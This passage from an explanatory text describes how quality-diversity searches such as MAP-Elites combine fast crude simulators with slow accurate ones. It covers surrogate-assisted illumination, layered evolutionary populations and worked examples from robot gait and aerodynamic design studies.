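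On simpler artificial tasks without such obstacles, using 32 repeats produced slightly steadier solutions, because the other method sometimes relied on too few samples. Heavy repetition is therefore safer when small improvements lead straight to good solutions than when the search must first pass through poor ones.

Steadiness may also conflict with speed. Flageat and colleagues ask the user to set an exchange rate between score and reproducibility. Suppose the user would give up 0.1 metres per second to reduce the spread of the robot's stopping points by 10 cm. A gait that covers 1.0 metre per second with a spread of 40 cm gets an adjusted score of 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. A gait that covers 0.8 metres per second with a spread of 10 cm gets 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and takes the cell. On the two-legged robot, all the methods that used such a rate produced better grids than those that did not, even by the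 usual measure of quality and variety. The evidence was weaker for the six-legged robot.

Asking for steadiness does nothing against bias, and it may even favour an exploit that works on every run of a faulty simulator.

### Letting a model fill the grid

If one accurate evaluation takes minutes or hours, even a graphics card cannot supply the millions that a grid needs. Gaier and colleagues' answer, *surrogate-assisted illumination*, uses a learned model (the surrogate) to fill the grid and saves the accurate simulator for improving the model. The model is a Gaussian process, as in multi-fidelity Bayesian optimization, and the method works as follows:

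1. Simulate a small set of designs spread evenly over the possibilities, and fit the model to their scores.
2. Run MAP-Elites on the model alone. Each design's score is its predicted score plus a constant times its uncertainty, so a cell goes to a design that is either promising or poorly understood.
3. Choose ten cells spread evenly across the grid, run the accurate simulator on their occupants, and refit the model with the results.
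4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the accurate evaluations run out.
5. Run MAP-Elites on the model once more, this time without the bonus for uncertainty. The result is a grid of the designs that the model predicts to be best.

Suppose design A has a predicted score of 5.0 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and design B has 4.8 with an uncertainty of 0.4. With a constant of 1, A gets 5.1 and B gets 5.2, so B takes the cell in step 2, but A takes it in step 5.

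Gaier and colleagues tested the method on the cross-section of an aircraft wing, aiming to cut drag while keeping lift and area. The grid sorted designs by the height of the wing's highest point and its position along the wing, and had 577 reachable cells. With 1,000 accurate evaluations, the method produced better designs than plain MAP-Elites did with 100,000. Its designs were comparable in quality to those of a standard optimizer that looks for one best design, which needed about 1,000 evaluations for a single cell, or 577,000 for the whole grid. Computing time fell less than the number of evaluations, from 6.5 hours for plain MAP-Elites to about 30 minutes, because the model also takes time to fit.

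Model error depended heavily on which designs received the accurate evaluations. Gaier and colleagues also built models from designs spread evenly over all the possibilities. For the best designs in each cell, these models had about ten times the average squared error of models built from promising and uncertain designs.

In the second test, each evaluation was a three-dimensional airflow simulation of the shell of a velomobile, an enclosed recumbent bicycle. The grid sorted shells by volume and curvature. The 1,000 simulations took more than a day of computing, and the modelling less than 20 minutes. Plain MAP-Elites would have needed over four months for 100,000 simulations, so it was not run and the saving is a projection.

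The predicted drag was within 5 percent of the simulated value for most of the shells in the final grids. One of the two ways of describing a shell could not produce shapes with both high volume and high curvature, so part of the grid was left empty, and more evaluations would not have filled it.

The method is harder to apply when finding a design's cell requires a simulation. The program could work out a shell's volume without simulating any airflow, but a robot's gait has to be run before anyone knows how long each foot touches the ground, so the model would have to predict the cell as well as the score. Fitting a standard Gaussian process also takes time proportional to the cube of the number of data points, and becomes impractical beyond a few thousand. Most entries in the final grid are predictions that were never checked in the accurate simulator. On the wing, 90 percent of the drag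 predictions were within 5 percent of the simulated value, but finding the other 10 percent would mean re-scoring all 577 designs, which would increase the budget by more than half.

### A wide cheap population beside a narrow accurate one

Robots can also evolve in both simulators at once. In *Physical Scaffolding Accelerates the Evolution of Robot Behavior* (2017), Buckingham and Bongard let robots start in a fast simulator and gradually colonize a slow one. Each robot moved along a line and had to catch two falling objects, after judging which would land first. The robot had no mass and changed direction instantly in the fast simulator, but had wheels, momentum and friction in the slow one.

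A robot's score came from up to 30 trials with different objects. Each robot carried a list that marked every trial as skipped, run in the fast simulator or run in the slow one, and the list mutated along with the controller. Selection favoured robots with small errors and more trials in the slow simulator, so the researchers never had to decide when a robot should change simulators. It also favoured robots from newer families, so that older families did not crowd out the new random robot added in each generation.

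Both groups had the same 13 hours of processor time for simulation, and each had 30 runs. The control group followed the same rules but had only the slow simulator. The researchers then measured the best robot's error by running every trial in the slow simulator.

The fast simulator gave no significant advantage with 10, 20 or 25 trials. With 30 trials, the hardest version, the robots that had used both simulators made smaller errors, and the difference began to appear after about eight hours. This held when the search could also change the slow robot's friction, wheel size and motor strength. Buckingham and Bongard then repeated the hardest version with every other combination of these three settings, and the fast simulator helped in only one of the seven, where only friction could change. They suggest that the body has to adapt before a controller from the fast simulator works in it.

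Two of the 11 comparisons showed a clear benefit. If the fast simulator never helped, 11 independent tests at the 5 percent level would still produce two or more such results about 10 percent of the time. The experiment therefore only weakly supports the idea for hard tasks. It was also designed to find one good controller, so it did not measure variety.

Mourad Sefrioui and Jacques Périaux proposed a more rigid arrangement in 2000, a genetic algorithm with separate populations in layers. The bottom layer searches widely with the fastest and crudest model, while the top layer makes small refinements with the most accurate one. Good candidates move up for a more accurate score, and candidates from above move down to start new searches.

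A layered search might evaluate 10 candidates in its top layer at 100 units of computing each, 40 in the middle layer at 10 units and 160 in the bottom layer at 1 unit. One generation would use 1,560 units and cover 210 candidates, whereas the accurate model alone would cover about 16 for the same computing. The bottom layer holds about three-quarters of the candidates but uses only about a tenth of the computing. A candidate that exploits errors in the crude model can take over the bottom layer, but it fails when it moves up, and the upper populations keep evolving without it.

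Whitney, Sefrioui and colleagues, in *Advances in Hierarchical, Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms for Aerodynamic Shape Optimisation*, used such layers to reconstruct the shapes of a nozzle and a wing section, and reported a considerable speed-up. They also developed an asynchronous version, which suits layers whose evaluation times differ widely because fast processors need not wait for slow ones. Giannakoglou (2006) describes later aerodynamic searches that combine models of different accuracy with learned surrogates and semi-isolated populations that regularly exchange promising designs. The isolation helps preserve variety because a successful family cannot spread through every population at once.

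### Matching the range of designs to the budget

The number of evaluations also affects how much freedom the designs should have. Nygaard, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Robots on Easy Mode*, built a gait controller for a four-legged robot and gave the controller a single complexity setting, from 0 to 100 percent. At 0, every gait parameter stays close to a safe value chosen by the designers. At 100, the parameters can vary widely, which allows faster but riskier gaits. The researchers evolved gaits for speed and stability in simulation, with 25 runs at each level of complexity.

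| Evaluations | Complexity that gave the best results |
|---|---|
| 64 or 128 | 10% |
| 512 or 2,048 | about 30% |
| 8,192 | 40–100% |

The wide range contained better gaits, but the search could not find them with few evaluations. Population size also grew with complexity, from 8 to 64, which may explain part of the pattern.

A small test on the physical robot agreed with the simulation. With 64 evaluations per run and three runs per setting, controllers at 0 and 20 percent complexity did about equally well, and those at 50 percent did considerably worse. The 50 percent gaits also made the robot fall several times, and the team had to stop for repairs.

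An engineer who moves from 8,192 low-fidelity evaluations to 128 high-fidelity ones should therefore also narrow the range of designs, and probably use a coarser grid. Experiments that give both simulators the same wide range may underestimate what the high-fidelity one can do. However, a narrower range makes the collection less varied because it excludes extreme gaits, probably including behaviours like the elbow walk.
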